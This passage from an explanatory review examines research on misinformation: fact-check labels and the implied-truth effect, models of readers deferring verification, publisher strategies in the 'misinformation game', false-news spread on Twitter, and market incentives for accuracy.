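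The team tested the idea on 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in 2017. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw no labels. The other saw six of the false headlines with Facebook's notice at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the notice lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 3.2 points and raised belief in the other headlines by 1.1 points, whether they were true or false.

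Facebook's notice was easy to overlook, so the second study used the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content. They were told that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and they indicated whether they would share each one.

| What participants saw | Would share the stamped false headlines | Would share the unstamped false headlines | Would share the unstamped true headlines |
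|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| The same, plus "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

Stamping some false headlines "FALSE" made people more willing to share the false headlines left unstamped. Among participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced that figure to 16% and removed the increase in sharing, as the theory predicts, because a headline without either stamp must then be unchecked. But the extra stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked, which would put accurate breaking news at a disadvantage.

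The experiment confirms that readers draw conclusions from a missing label, but average willingness to share false headlines still fell from 29.8% to about 21%, because three-quarters of those headlines carried a stamp. Willingness to share fell 13.7 points for each stamped headline and rose 6.4 points for each unstamped one, so the effects balance when 32% carry a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that labeling would increase the total only if fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of falsehoods.

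That calculation assumes unstamped headlines would gain just as much if stamps were rare, but they probably wouldn't. If fact-checkers examined only 5% of stories, the chance that an unflagged story was false would fall from 50% to 48.7%, a drop of 1.3 points instead of 30. Suppose the gain in sharing for unstamped falsehoods shrinks in proportion, from 6.4 points to about 0.3. Stamps would still reduce the total sharing of falsehoods, because a 13.7-point drop on 5% of them lowers the average by 0.7 points, more than twice what the gain on the other 95% would add. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked.

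The danger is greater if readers overestimate how much fact-checkers cover, and a real feed doesn't show them a figure like the 75% in the experiment. Labels also arrive late. According to an email leaked from Facebook in 2017, the company took more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until then, the article circulated unlabeled among others that had labels. Fact-checkers also tend to label only blatant fabrications, so readers may assume that a misleading account of real events has been checked and found accurate.

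Neither study measured attention. An unlabelled headline may gain because people think someone has verified it or, as in Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, because they examine it less closely. These two explanations call for different remedies. "TRUE" stamps correct a mistaken belief about which stories fact-checkers have examined, but they could make readers even less attentive by giving them another reason not to check for themselves.

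### Leaving the checking to others

Readers may also skip checking a story because they assume that the people who shared it before them already checked it. *Fake News Propagation and Detection* (Papanastasiou, 2020) models readers who receive the same story one after another. Each can share it, block it or make the effort to find out whether it is true. Papanastasiou proves that invented stories can spread widely even if every reader wants to share only the truth.

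*Detection of Fake News in Tree Propagation Networks* (Georgiadis, 2021) models a reader who gets a payoff of 1 for sharing a true story or blocking a false one, and 0 for sharing a false story or blocking a true one. Checking always leads to the right decision but lowers the payoff by K, which is less than a half. A reader who thinks the story has a probability q of being false therefore expects 1 − q from sharing it without checking, q from blocking it without checking, and 1 − K from checking. The best choice is to share unchecked if q is below K, check if q is between K and 1 − K, and block if q is above 1 − K.

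Let checking cost 0.2. Suppose that 60% of readers are sceptics, who think a certain kind of story has a 30% chance of being false, and the other 40% are trusting and put it at 10%. A sceptic who receives the story first will check it, and a trusting reader will share it straight away. The second reader sees only that the first one shared the story. A true story always gets through the first reader, while a false one gets through only 40% of the time, when that reader is trusting. If the second reader is a sceptic, the chance of falsehood is now

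0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 14.6%

This is below 20%, so the sceptic shares the story without checking it. Later readers don't check either, because a share by someone who would never have checked gives them no new information. If the first reader was trusting, a false story then spreads unchecked.

The second reader is acting sensibly, and 14.6% is the right estimate if the sceptics' original 30% was right. But a check would take only 0.2 in effort, and the second reader doesn't consider that it would spare everyone further down the line a 14.6% chance of passing on a falsehood. Downs described the same problem of shared benefits for voters, who leave the work to others. The reader does this too, but also believes that somebody may already have done the work.

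That belief is often wrong, since most people who share links on Facebook have not clicked on them there, as the earlier data showed. Suppose the second reader thinks that 60% of readers check before sharing, when only 10% do. A false story then gets past the first reader 90% of the time, and the actual chance that a shared story is false is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7), or 28%, which is high enough that the second reader should have checked. Seeing that many friends have shared a story should reassure a reader only if some of them looked into it.

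Georgiadis extends the model from a line to a tree, in which each person who shares a story sends it to several followers. Here too, after a critical round, a reader does best to share without checking. This matters more in a tree because the number of people multiplies from one round to the next. If everyone has three followers and everyone shares, the fifth round after the first reader contains 243 people.

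Papanastasiou also asks when the platform should do the checking. *Combating Fake News* (2019), a survey of research on detecting and containing false stories, explains that the platform has less need to inspect a story that is probably true, or a doubtful one that readers are likely to verify themselves. Its inspections are most valuable for stories that look sound enough for readers to accept without checking but are false often enough to do harm. Many platforms do the opposite, because users and software mostly flag stories that already look suspicious.

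### Knowing the feed

Readers in Papanastasiou's model need to know how often people check, while those in Danenberg and Fudenberg's need to know what fraction of the stories on the platform are true. Danenberg and Fudenberg justify this assumption as an approximation for a feed that changes slowly and in which the truth about recent stories has already come out. The approximation suits a sports rumour, which the next match will settle, better than a claim about secret payments to a minister, which may never be resolved.

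Trusting the feed too much or too little can do harm. If readers think that 95% of the feed is true when only 60% is, their attention is 3% instead of 28%, and 77% of the mildly interesting falsehoods get past them instead of 58%. If they think that less than 44% is true when 95% is, they share nothing, and the true stories spread no further. In the surveys that Pfänder and Altay combined, people doubted true stories slightly more than they believed false ones, which suggests that readers could be too suspicious. Alarming them about false news could therefore reduce the sharing of true stories as well.

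Danenberg and Fudenberg also assume that a true story never looks false. More attention can then only help, and readers who share both kinds of story never reject a true one, though people in the surveys often did. If scrutiny leads readers to reject accurate reports that sound unlikely, the model overstates how much careful readers improve the feed. It also has readers draw stories at random, whereas real platforms show stories that get the most engagement to more people.

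The assumption that readers choose their attention is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments on accuracy prompts. A prompt contains no information about the feed, so a reader who had already weighed the effort of looking closely against the benefit would have no reason to react. But prompts reduced intended sharing of false headlines by about 10% in surveys, so at least some inattention is not a choice. The rest might be a choice, and the two kinds would respond differently to a worsening feed. If the feed went from 95% to 60% true, readers who never think about accuracy would let through the same proportion of falsehoods, while in the model, where readers choose their attention, that proportion drops from 77% to 58%.

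## How can a publisher get readers who want the truth to engage with falsehoods?

In the model of chosen attention, publishers post false stories at a fixed rate, whatever readers do. But a real publisher can see how many people clicked on its last story before it chooses the next one. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) shows with game theory that a publisher can use this information to get more engagement with its false stories than with its true ones, even from readers who would rather have the truth. If that happens in practice, engagement figures are a poor guide to what readers want.

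### The misinformation game

Stewart and colleagues model a publisher and a reader who interact repeatedly. In each round the publisher sends a true or false story, and the reader either engages with it or ignores it. A reader who wants the truth gains from engaging with a true story, loses from engaging with a false one, and gets 0 from ignoring either. In most of the simulations the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. A publisher that wants to spread falsehoods gains only when the reader engages with a false story, while a mainstream publisher gains only when the reader engages with a true one.

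Four numbers describe how the publisher chooses whether the next story is true. After a true story, the next one is true with probability A_t if the reader ignored the last story and A_t + g_t if the reader engaged with it. After a false story, the two probabilities are A_f and A_f + g_f. If g_t and g_f are both zero, the publisher ignores engagement. Otherwise the publisher has a responsive strategy, meaning that engagement with the last story can change the probability that the next one is true.

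For example, a publisher could have A_t = 0.8, A_f = 0.9, g_t = −0.6 and g_f = −0.7. If the reader ignores a story, the chance that the next one is true is 80% after a true story and 90% after a false one. If the reader engages, that chance drops to 20% in both cases.

The reader may judge the current story, remember the last one, or do neither:

chance of engaging = a₀ × (1 if the story is true, 0 if false) + (1 − a₀) × a₁ × p + (1 − a₀) × (1 − a₁) × p₀

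Here a₀ is the probability that the reader recognises whether the story is true, in which case they engage only if it is. Otherwise, with probability a₁, they go by their last experience of the publisher and engage with probability p, which depends on whether the last story was true and whether they engaged with it. If they do neither, they engage out of habit with probability p₀.

### A relation that readers cannot change

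Let v_f be the fraction of all the publisher's stories that are false. Let v_tc be the fraction that are true and get the reader's engagement, and v_fc the fraction that are false and get it. Over many rounds,

v_f = [1 − A_t − g_f·v_fc − g_t·v_tc] / (1 − A_t + A_f)

The proof, in the supplement to a preprint of the paper, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021), is short. In the long run, the fraction of true stories is the same whether one counts each story or the story that follows it. The publisher's rule gives the chance that the following story is true, so

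1 − v_f = A_t·(1 − v_f) + g_t·v_tc + A_f·v_f + g_f·v_fc

and rearranging this gives the relation. The reader's tastes, memory and reasons for clicking appear nowhere in it. They matter only through how often the reader engages with each kind of story, so the relation holds for any reader, including one who remembers every story the publisher ever sent. Stewart and colleagues adapted the idea from work by William Press and Freeman Dyson on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. Press and Dyson showed that one player can impose a relation of this kind on both players' scores.

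With the example publisher, four readers fare as follows.

| Reader | Stories that are false | True stories engaged with, out of all stories | False stories engaged with, out of all stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Engages with half, at random | 48% | 26% | 24% |
| Engages with everything | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Engages only with true stories | 47% | 53% | 0% |

The last reader can tell true stories from false ones perfectly. Nearly half of what they receive is still false, because the publisher responds to each click on a true story by making a false one more likely.

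The relation determines how many falsehoods come with a given amount of engagement, but it doesn't make anybody engage, and readers can always leave. It also assumes that the publisher keeps to one rule for a long time, which a site that changes its editor or strategy every few months would not do.

### How falsehoods pull ahead

Suppose now that the reader can't tell true stories from false ones, remembers nothing, and engages at random with some percentage of the stories. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, the reader does best by engaging with about 40% of the example publisher's stories, which gives an average payoff of 0.30 per story. The payoff falls to zero at 80% and is negative above that.

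A reader who kept close track of these results would settle near 40%. Stewart and colleagues assume that most readers don't. In their simulations a reader tries out a slightly different habit, compares its payoff (w_new) with that of the old one (w_old), and adopts it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[σ × (w_old − w_new)])

where σ measures how much attention the reader pays to payoffs. Going from 80% to 85% engagement lowers the payoff from 0 to −0.08. With σ = 1, the reader makes this change 48% of the time they consider it, which is almost a coin toss. With σ = 100 they make it about once in 4,000 times. The inattentive reader's engagement therefore wanders up and down, and the publisher sends more falsehoods whenever it is up.

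For example, suppose the publisher sends this reader 100 stories during a quiet spell and 100 during a busy spell, and the reader engages with 20% of the first set and 90% of the second.

| | True stories sent | Engaged with | False stories sent | Engaged with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet spell | 70 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| Busy spell | 27 | 24 | 73 | 66 |
| Total | 97 | 38 (39%) | 103 | 72 (70%) |

Within each spell, the reader engages with true and false stories at the same rate. Across both spells combined, false stories get 70% engagement and true stories get 39%, only because the publisher sent most of its falsehoods in the spell when the reader engaged with nearly everything.

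Stewart and colleagues illustrate the same process with 100 readers and a publisher that switches abruptly between true and false stories. The publisher sends true stories until about half of the readers engage with one, then sends falsehoods until engagement falls to about a quarter, and then returns to the truth. In the University of St Andrews' *New research shows how attention lapses are exploited by fake news sites*, Stewart says that tired or overwhelmed people get into the habit of clicking on a site's stories, and the site exposes them to more and more false news until they drift away.

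To find out which publisher strategies work best, Stewart and colleagues drew 100 million at random and let an inattentive reader who wanted the truth adapt to each. They counted a misinformation publisher as successful if more than half of its stories were false and its engagement per false story was in the top 10%. All the successful misinformation publishers responded to more engagement by publishing more falsehoods. Their readers engaged with 65% of the false stories and 33% of the true ones. For successful mainstream publishers, the figures were 35% and 67%.

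Some of that gap arises because the team chose these publishers for their high engagement with falsehoods. Across all the random strategies, readers were slightly more likely to engage with true stories. But selection can't produce the gap without feedback. If a publisher sends falsehoods at a constant rate, an inattentive reader engages with true and false stories equally often, and a reader who pays any attention to accuracy engages more often with true ones.

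About 72% of the successful misinformation publishers used an especially aggressive rule, which keeps the fraction of stories that are false at least as large as the fraction the reader engages with. In several simulations, Stewart and colleagues used a publisher of this type that is far harsher than the one above. After a true story that the reader ignores, its next story is always true, but after a true story that the reader engages with, the next is true only 10% of the time. If a reader engages with stories at random, half of this publisher's stories are false when the reader engages with one in ten, and 90% are false when the reader engages with half.

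### True stories as bait

Even a perfectly rational reader can end up engaging with falsehoods, as long as the publisher includes enough truth. A reader who can't tell the stories apart gains on average by engaging with all of them if the fraction that is true exceeds

loss from a false story / (gain from a true story + loss from a false story)

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, this reader will engage if more than a third of the stories are true, so a publisher could make almost two-thirds of them false and keep the reader. The reader in the earlier worked example, who has more to lose from a falsehood, would stay only if more than two-thirds of the stories were true. A publisher that sent only false stories would lose both readers.

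A publisher can use this bait without feedback on how readers engage. The bait explains why a site that wants to spread falsehoods also publishes true stories, but not why its false stories would get more engagement than its true ones. To get that result, the publisher has to time its falsehoods to the reader's habits. MIT's David Rand, one of the researchers, explains in MIT Sloan's *How news producers can drive consumers toward misinformation* (2024) that the most effective strategy is to mix true and false stories, increasing the falsehoods as readers engage more and let down their guard.

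### Which readers it works on

Stewart and colleagues then let the publisher and reader adapt to each other, and varied how strongly readers preferred true stories and how much attention they paid to payoffs. When the publisher wanted to spread falsehoods, the results fell into three regions.

| Region | What readers prefer | Attention to payoffs | Which stories get more engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
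| F1 | True stories | High | True |
| F2 | True stories | Low to moderate | False |
| F3 | False stories | Any | False |

Anyone who sees only the engagement figures cannot tell F2 from F3. The results are reversed for a mainstream publisher. If its readers prefer falsehoods but give little attention to payoffs, they still engage more with its true stories.

Readers in these calculations never judge the story in front of them (a₀ = 0). This is an extreme assumption, and the pattern depends on readers hardly ever judging stories. In the example of the quiet and busy spells, suppose the reader recognises whether a story is true one time in five and otherwise behaves as before. The publisher would then get 55% engagement with its true stories and 53% with its false ones, so the false stories would no longer lead. Pennycook and colleagues' estimates of how often people consider accuracy before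 sharing ranged from 7% to 60%. If the higher estimates applied to ordinary feeds, and people usually judged correctly once they thought about accuracy, few readers would be in region F2.

Remembering what the publisher sent last time helps readers much less. Stewart and colleagues found that successful misinformation publishers still got more engagement with false stories from readers who went by the last story, and that a longer memory changed little. Memory mainly helped readers who also paid close attention to payoffs. They engaged more with true stories, whereas without memory they stopped engaging with the publisher altogether.

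When the reader also followed several mainstream sites, they engaged with more falsehoods from the one bad site. That site then made up only a small part of what they gained or lost from news, so they had less reason to correct a bad habit in how they engaged with it.

### Why targeting matters

The publisher's timing works only if it can track how individual readers' engagement rises and falls. Suppose it sends the same stories to two people, one in a quiet spell and the other in a busy one, who later swap. Their average engagement is 55% throughout, so the publisher sends a constant mixture, about half of it false. True and false stories then both get 55% engagement, and falsehoods lose their lead even though the readers' habits have not changed.

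Stewart and colleagues measure targeting as 1/G, where G is the number of independent groups of readers who get the same stories. A group can be one person or thousands, as long as its members' engagement rises and falls together. In their simulations, the gap between false and true stories shrank as G grew, and vanished when targeting was weak. Total engagement did not change.

Few news sites can send each reader a different mixture of stories, but platforms do it all the time. Stewart and colleagues allow the sender in their game to be a platform promoting other people's stories, and suggest that social media algorithms can do the targeting on a publisher's behalf. To match the rule in the game, though, an algorithm would have to respond to engagement with any of a site's stories by showing more of the false ones, rather than showing people more of what they click on. A big event such as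 an election could also raise most readers' engagement at the same time, and then a publisher would need no targeting.

### A wrong guess that confirms itself

A publisher can get these readers to engage with falsehoods without intending to. Stewart and colleagues also consider publishers that earn the same from engagement with any story but start with different assumptions about what their readers prefer. A publisher that assumes readers prefer falsehoods, perhaps because they are more novel, responds to high engagement by sending more false stories. Those stories then get more engagement, which appears to confirm the assumption. Publishers that assume readers prefer the truth, or assume nothing, get more engagement with true stories.

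Falsehood does not raise engagement in the example, but an editor at such a site would conclude that it does, because overall engagement is 70% for false stories and 39% for true ones. The editor could discover the error with a simple trial in which, for a few weeks, the site chooses at random whether each story is true, regardless of how the last one did. In the example, engagement would then be 55% for both kinds. Studying the old records more carefully would not reveal the error unless the publisher compared true and false stories from the same days.

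In the simulations, the mistake persisted only when readers were largely inattentive to both accuracy and payoffs. It also costs the publisher money, because readers who want the truth would engage more with a site that reliably published it. An editor who wants only clicks would therefore do better to publish true stories.

### Accuracy and engagement on Facebook

To see which region real readers are in, Stewart and colleagues took 20 mainstream sites and 20 that earlier research had classed as misinformation sites. In November 2020 they collected the 25 most recent stories from each site, 1,000 in all, along with each story's number of Facebook likes, comments and shares. Taking the latest stories avoided sampling only popular ones. A thousand Americans from Mechanical Turk each read 20 headlines with their opening lines and said on a seven-point scale whether they thought each story was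 true. That gave 20,000 ratings, or 20 per headline.

Many headlines from misinformation sites seemed plausible. Headlines from these sites had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 5.05 for mainstream headlines, where 4 is the middle of the scale. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen headline from a misinformation site would seem more believable than one from a mainstream site about one time in six. This fits the idea that these sites publish believable stories as bait, but they may also copy true stories from news agencies because that is the cheapest way to fill a page.

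Within each site, Stewart and colleagues then compared how believable a headline was with how much engagement it got. The average correlation was +0.13 for mainstream sites (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23) and −0.11 for misinformation sites (−0.22 to −0.01). The interval for misinformation sites only just excludes zero. A headline rated one point more believable got about 20% more engagement on a mainstream site and about 15% less on a misinformation site. Believability explains only 1–2% of the variation in engagement within a site.

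Stewart and colleagues suggest that this correlation could help identify outlets trying to spread misinformation, and MIT Sloan advises readers to treat very high engagement on obviously implausible articles as a warning sign. But with only 25 stories from a site, the margin of error on its correlation is about ±0.4, and reliably distinguishing −0.11 from zero would take about 650 stories. An outlet with a negative correlation may also have made an honest mistake about its readers, like the editor above.

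### What readers say they prefer

The Facebook figures could arise either because readers of misinformation sites prefer falsehoods (F3) or because they prefer the truth but publishers exploit their inattention (F2). To decide between these explanations, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 511 Americans, 124 of whom said they regularly used at least one misinformation site. They also used Twitter advertisements to recruit 119 people who had shared links to such sites. Participants saw headlines, half of them true, and said whether they thought each story was true and whether they would click on it or share it.

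In every group, people were more willing to click on and share the stories they believed. Among the Twitter users, a headline that a person rated one standard deviation more accurate scored about 0.49 standard deviations higher on willingness to click and 0.64 higher on willingness to share. Among the survey participants who used misinformation sites, the relationships were slightly stronger (0.66 and 0.68), and at least as strong as among participants who didn't use them. The results held when the researchers replaced participants' own ratings with fact-checkers' verdicts. They concluded that readers of misinformation sites are in region F2.

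What people say they would click on may differ from what they do click on. In the experiment by Guriev and colleagues, for example, most people who chose a tweet never posted it. Asking for accuracy ratings first may also have changed the answers, as it did in Study 6, so Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 516 new participants and left out the accuracy questions. Users of misinformation sites still preferred the more believable headlines, but the coefficients fell from almost 0.7 to about 0.05. Most of that drop is probably because the researchers had to use average ratings from the earlier survey, which only roughly reflect what each new participant believed. When they averaged the answers for each headline, believability explained 20% of the differences in willingness to click among these users and 17% of the differences in willingness to share. It is therefore hard to say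 how strong the preference is.

The surveys also excluded many of the people the theory is about. Of the 206 Twitter users who began the survey, the researchers dropped 87 (42%) for failing an attention check. This is normal practice, and the aim was to measure preferences, not attention. But it leaves open whether inattentive users have the same preferences as the rest.

### Other explanations of the same figures

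The argument for region F2 works by elimination, so it depends on its list of possibilities being complete. The list comes from the game, in which readers differ only in how much they value truth and how attentive they are.

This explanation leaves out novelty. Stewart and colleagues reply that if people simply liked novel falsehoods, those stories would also do better on mainstream sites, where they in fact do worse. But that assumes both kinds of site have similar readers. People who follow a conspiracy site on Facebook have chosen it, perhaps for stories they can't find elsewhere. They may ignore the agency reports it copies, which they have already seen, and engage with its strange stories. Followers of a mainstream newspaper may find an implausible headline irritating. Falsehoods would then get more engagement on one kind of site and less on the other, even if no publisher reacted to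 engagement.

Readers of misinformation sites may also believe stories that the raters doubted. The raters on Mechanical Turk were younger than the sites' likely audience and leaned slightly Democratic. Using only the ratings of Republican-leaning participants made no significant difference, but the average Republican on Mechanical Turk is not a regular Infowars reader. A follower who likes a false story because it seems true wants accuracy but has misjudged the story. This is the confusion account described earlier, and it fits both the Facebook data and the survey answers.

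*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes, unlike the misinformation game, that a falsehood immediately attracts extra attention. The falsehood also lowers its source's credibility, which is a running average of past behaviour. After each story, credibility becomes λ times its old value, plus 1 − λ if the story was true. With λ = 0.9, a single falsehood lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9, and five true stories in a row bring it back to 0.94. When two political camps compete for public opinion under these rules, the most partisan outlets spread most of the falsehoods and the centrist ones protect their credibility. Because the model assumes that falsehoods attract readers, it can't show whether they do. But it shows that familiar patterns of misinformation can arise even when publishers don't watch each reader's habits.

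The most important gap is that Stewart and colleagues did not observe any publisher changing its output in response to engagement. Their theory predicts that a publisher like the one in the example would follow 80% of its ignored true stories with another true one, but only 20% of its successful true stories. Researchers could test this by tracking a site's posts in order for several months. Twenty-five stories from one moment are too few, and Facebook's public totals combine thousands of readers whose individual ups and downs mostly cancel out. The game shows that falsehoods can get more engagement than true stories on misinformation sites even when readers want the truth. The data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, and Stewart and colleagues say that novelty may still play a part.

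### Does false news spread faster than the truth?

The best-known evidence that people prefer falsehood comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They studied claims on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. These claims spread in about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its chain of retweets, involving some 3 million people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true claims. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

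The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, were less active and were newer to Twitter than those who spread the truth. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally, so they did not explain the difference in spread. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty did. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of the rumours each had retweeted with a sample of the tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more than true ones from what people had been seeing, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers noted that they could not claim novelty causes retweets. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* proposes a related explanation based on the emotion that a rumour carries.

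Stewart and colleagues offer another explanation. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims from misinformation sources, where the theory predicts that falsehoods get more engagement whatever readers prefer. Consistent with this, studies that used a more balanced set of sources found that true stories got at least as much engagement as false ones.

Three features of the Twitter study count against publishers' strategy as the explanation for its results. Vosoughi and colleagues counted any factual claim in a tweet as news, so many cascades began with ordinary users, who are unlikely to have had a strategy for responding to readers. Also, at every step along the chain, more people retweeted falsehoods than true claims, mostly passing on something that a friend or stranger had sent them. A publisher's timing could explain why its own followers engage, but hardly why people ten retweets away do.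 Finally, to check whether the fact-checkers' choices had produced the result, the researchers had three students investigate 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The students agreed on 90% of them and found almost the same differences between true and false claims.

That second sample weakens the objection about fact-checked claims but doesn't remove it, because software had identified the stories in it as rumours. The true claims in the main sample were unusual too. The researchers found them through replies that linked to a fact-checking site, so somebody had thought each one worth checking, and nobody thinks that about most accurate news. The comparison is therefore between false rumours and true stories that sounded like rumours, and it provides little evidence about how an ordinary accurate report would spread.

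Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoided this problem by including every link to a rated news site. They collected nearly 11 million posts from seven platforms, mostly from January 2024, and compared posts by the same user. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. This gap is much smaller than the one between false and true stories on Twitter, though it reflects the quality of the site, not the truth of the story. The gap came more from weak engagement with famous outlets such as the New York Times than from strong engagement with low-quality ones.

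The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. No algorithm there tailors the mix of stories to each reader, so the targeting that the misinformation game needs is mostly missing. Mosleh and colleagues, who include one of the game's designers, suggest that users may simply prefer novel, negative or moralising content. Feedback from engagement to posting is still possible. Comparing posts by the same user removes fixed differences between users, such as the number of followers, but not changes over time. A person who posts more links to bad sites when their followers are more inclined to engage would produce the same result, as the publisher did with its quiet and busy spells.

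## Does the market reward accuracy when few readers check?

Every publisher has to decide whether to verify each story, even if it never adjusts its output to its readers' habits. Verification takes time and money, and a publisher that depends on its income will pay for it only if accurate stories eventually earn more than careless ones.

### How reputation can reward accuracy

The threat of losing readers can make verification profitable, but only if readers discover falsehoods often enough. Suppose that verifying a story costs $500, an unverified story has a 20% chance of being false, and a publisher loses future business worth $10,000 whenever readers discover that it printed a falsehood. If readers always find out, skipping verification saves $500 but loses $2,000 on average, so even a publisher that cares only about money will verify. Verification pays only when readers discover more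 than one falsehood in four. If they discover one in twenty, the expected loss from skipping it is $100, which is less than the $500 saved.

Readers do not have to catch every error themselves, because a rival newspaper can win customers by exposing one. Competition can therefore strengthen the pressure on newspapers to be accurate. But its effect on bias depends on whether readers value accuracy and can verify it, according to work by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) that Capozza and colleagues review.

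Without verification, an accurate report can hurt an outlet's reputation. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models readers who care only about accuracy but do not know how good an outlet is, so they trust it more when it reports what they already expected. For example, suppose readers think a minister is 80% likely to be honest. They also think a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or mediocre, meaning right 60% of the time. If the newspaper reports that the minister is honest, their estimate of the chance that it is excellent rises from 50% to 59%. If it reports that the minister took a bribe, their estimate falls to 31%, even if the report is true.

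A publisher protects its reputation by agreeing with its readers when nobody ever finds out the truth, but this incentive reverses if the truth comes out. If readers learn that the minister did take the bribe, their estimate of the chance that the newspaper that reported it is excellent rises to 62.5%, and they know that a newspaper that called the minister honest is not excellent.

In *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, Panova (2026) finds that competition helps sustain informative reporting when people's shared expectations are fairly precise, but undermines it when they are vague.

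Readers also value accuracy less than the hopeful account requires. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth in which people wanted less news from an outlet when they learned that it was biased against their side, but not when it was biased in their favour. The researchers estimated that readers give about equal weight to accuracy and to having their beliefs confirmed. A publisher that slants its news towards its audience may therefore lose few readers even if they notice the slant.

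### Why inventing stories can pay

Readers trade their attention for online news before they can judge its quality. Chan (2026) argues that this leads to adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones in advance and the cheap, bad ones drive out the rest. A reader who regrets a click can only avoid the publisher next time, which requires noticing both that the story was false and who published it.

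Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, give three reasons why publishers can supply false news in equilibrium, meaning that nobody involved would gain by acting differently. Inventing a story is cheaper than finding out what happened, readers cannot easily tell that it is false, and some readers enjoy news that supports their side. These publishers also do not try to build a lasting reputation. They make what they can from the first clicks, so the threat of losing future business does not deter them.

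An invented story can cost far less to produce than a reported one. If advertising brings in $5 per thousand views, an invented article that costs $20 in labor breaks even after 4,000 views, while an investigation that costs $2,000 needs 400,000.

Easier checking would not eliminate the false news business, because some readers would still choose stories that flatter their party. It would also survive if everyone wanted only the truth, because some people would still click before they knew a story was false. In Allcott and Gentzkow's account, false news gives some readers pleasure but makes it harder for voters to work out which candidate they prefer. Its reach may be limited, since they estimated that the average American adult saw only a few fake stories before the 2016 election. Their theory explains why false news exists better than it explains how much of it people see.

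### Who pays for accuracy in a network

On social media, readers can reward accurate publishers immediately by sharing stories that seem sound. *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (Kranton and McAdams, 2024) models how much publishers gain from this. Each publisher chooses whether to pay to verify its story, and its revenue is proportional to the fraction of readers who see the story. Verified stories are high quality, meaning likely enough to be true that readers would want to share them, and unverified stories are low quality.

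Each reader sees a given story directly from its publisher with probability τ. These readers get a private hint about its quality, which is more reliable for some people than for others, and share the story if they think it is more likely to be good than bad. Everyone also sees what the people they follow share. If each reader follows d people,

chance of seeing a good story = 1 − (1 − τ)(1 − τβ_H)^d

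chance of seeing a poor story = 1 − (1 − τ)(1 − τβ_L)^d

where β_H and β_L are the probabilities that someone who sees a good or poor story directly will share it. The difference between the two chances is a publisher's only financial reward for verification.

If 60% of stories are good, τ is 10%, and the reliability of people's hints is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, readers share 84% of the good stories they see directly and 36% of the poor ones.

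| People each reader follows | Readers who see a good story | Readers who see a poor story | Extra audience for a good story, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 4 |
| 5 | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| 17 | 80% | 52% | 28 |
| 50 | 99% | 86% | 13 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

If verification costs a tenth of what a publisher would earn from reaching everyone, verifying is profitable when readers follow 5, 17 or 50 people, but not when they follow one or 100. A few connections help good stories travel further than poor ones, but with many connections, almost every reader follows somebody who shared the poor story too.

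The table holds the fraction of good stories fixed at 60%, but that fraction would change as publishers responded to these rewards. Kranton and McAdams prove that most stories can be good only if readers follow neither too few people nor too many. As the number of people they follow grows without limit, the only publishers that still verify are those that would do so without any financial reward. Kranton and McAdams call this the "plight of the crowd". Readers with that many connections can identify every good story by how many people shared it, but few stories are good.

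The reward also depends on readers judging stories before they share them. Suppose only one reader in five does so, and the rest share 60% of what they see, whether it is good or poor. For readers who follow 17 people, the extra audience for a good story then falls from 28 points to about 5, and verifying stories is no longer profitable. Readers who share without thinking about accuracy therefore spread existing falsehoods and also remove a publisher's reason to avoid producing them.

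Kranton and McAdams assume that publishers cannot build individual reputations. They note that if publishing poor stories did cost a publisher revenue through its reputation, the effect would be the same as lowering the cost of verification by that amount. In the example, a reputational loss equal to 8% of full-audience revenue would cut the effective cost of verifying from 10% to 2% of that revenue, and verification would just about pay for itself even if readers followed 100 people.

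In an extension of the model, readers choose how much effort to put into looking at news directly. If looking is easy, everyone does some of it, and the plight of the crowd remains, with good stories losing their advantage as readers follow more people. If looking takes too much effort, nobody does it and no story spreads. In between, readers who follow more people leave more of the looking to them, which limits how many people look at any one story and might pass it on. Good stories then keep some advantage however many people readers follow. Making news easier to reach can therefore make it less accurate.

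### How fakes can make publishers more careful

Kranton and McAdams also add to their model outsiders who produce only low-quality stories that readers cannot distinguish from those of genuine publishers. A small number of these outsiders can lead genuine publishers to verify more.

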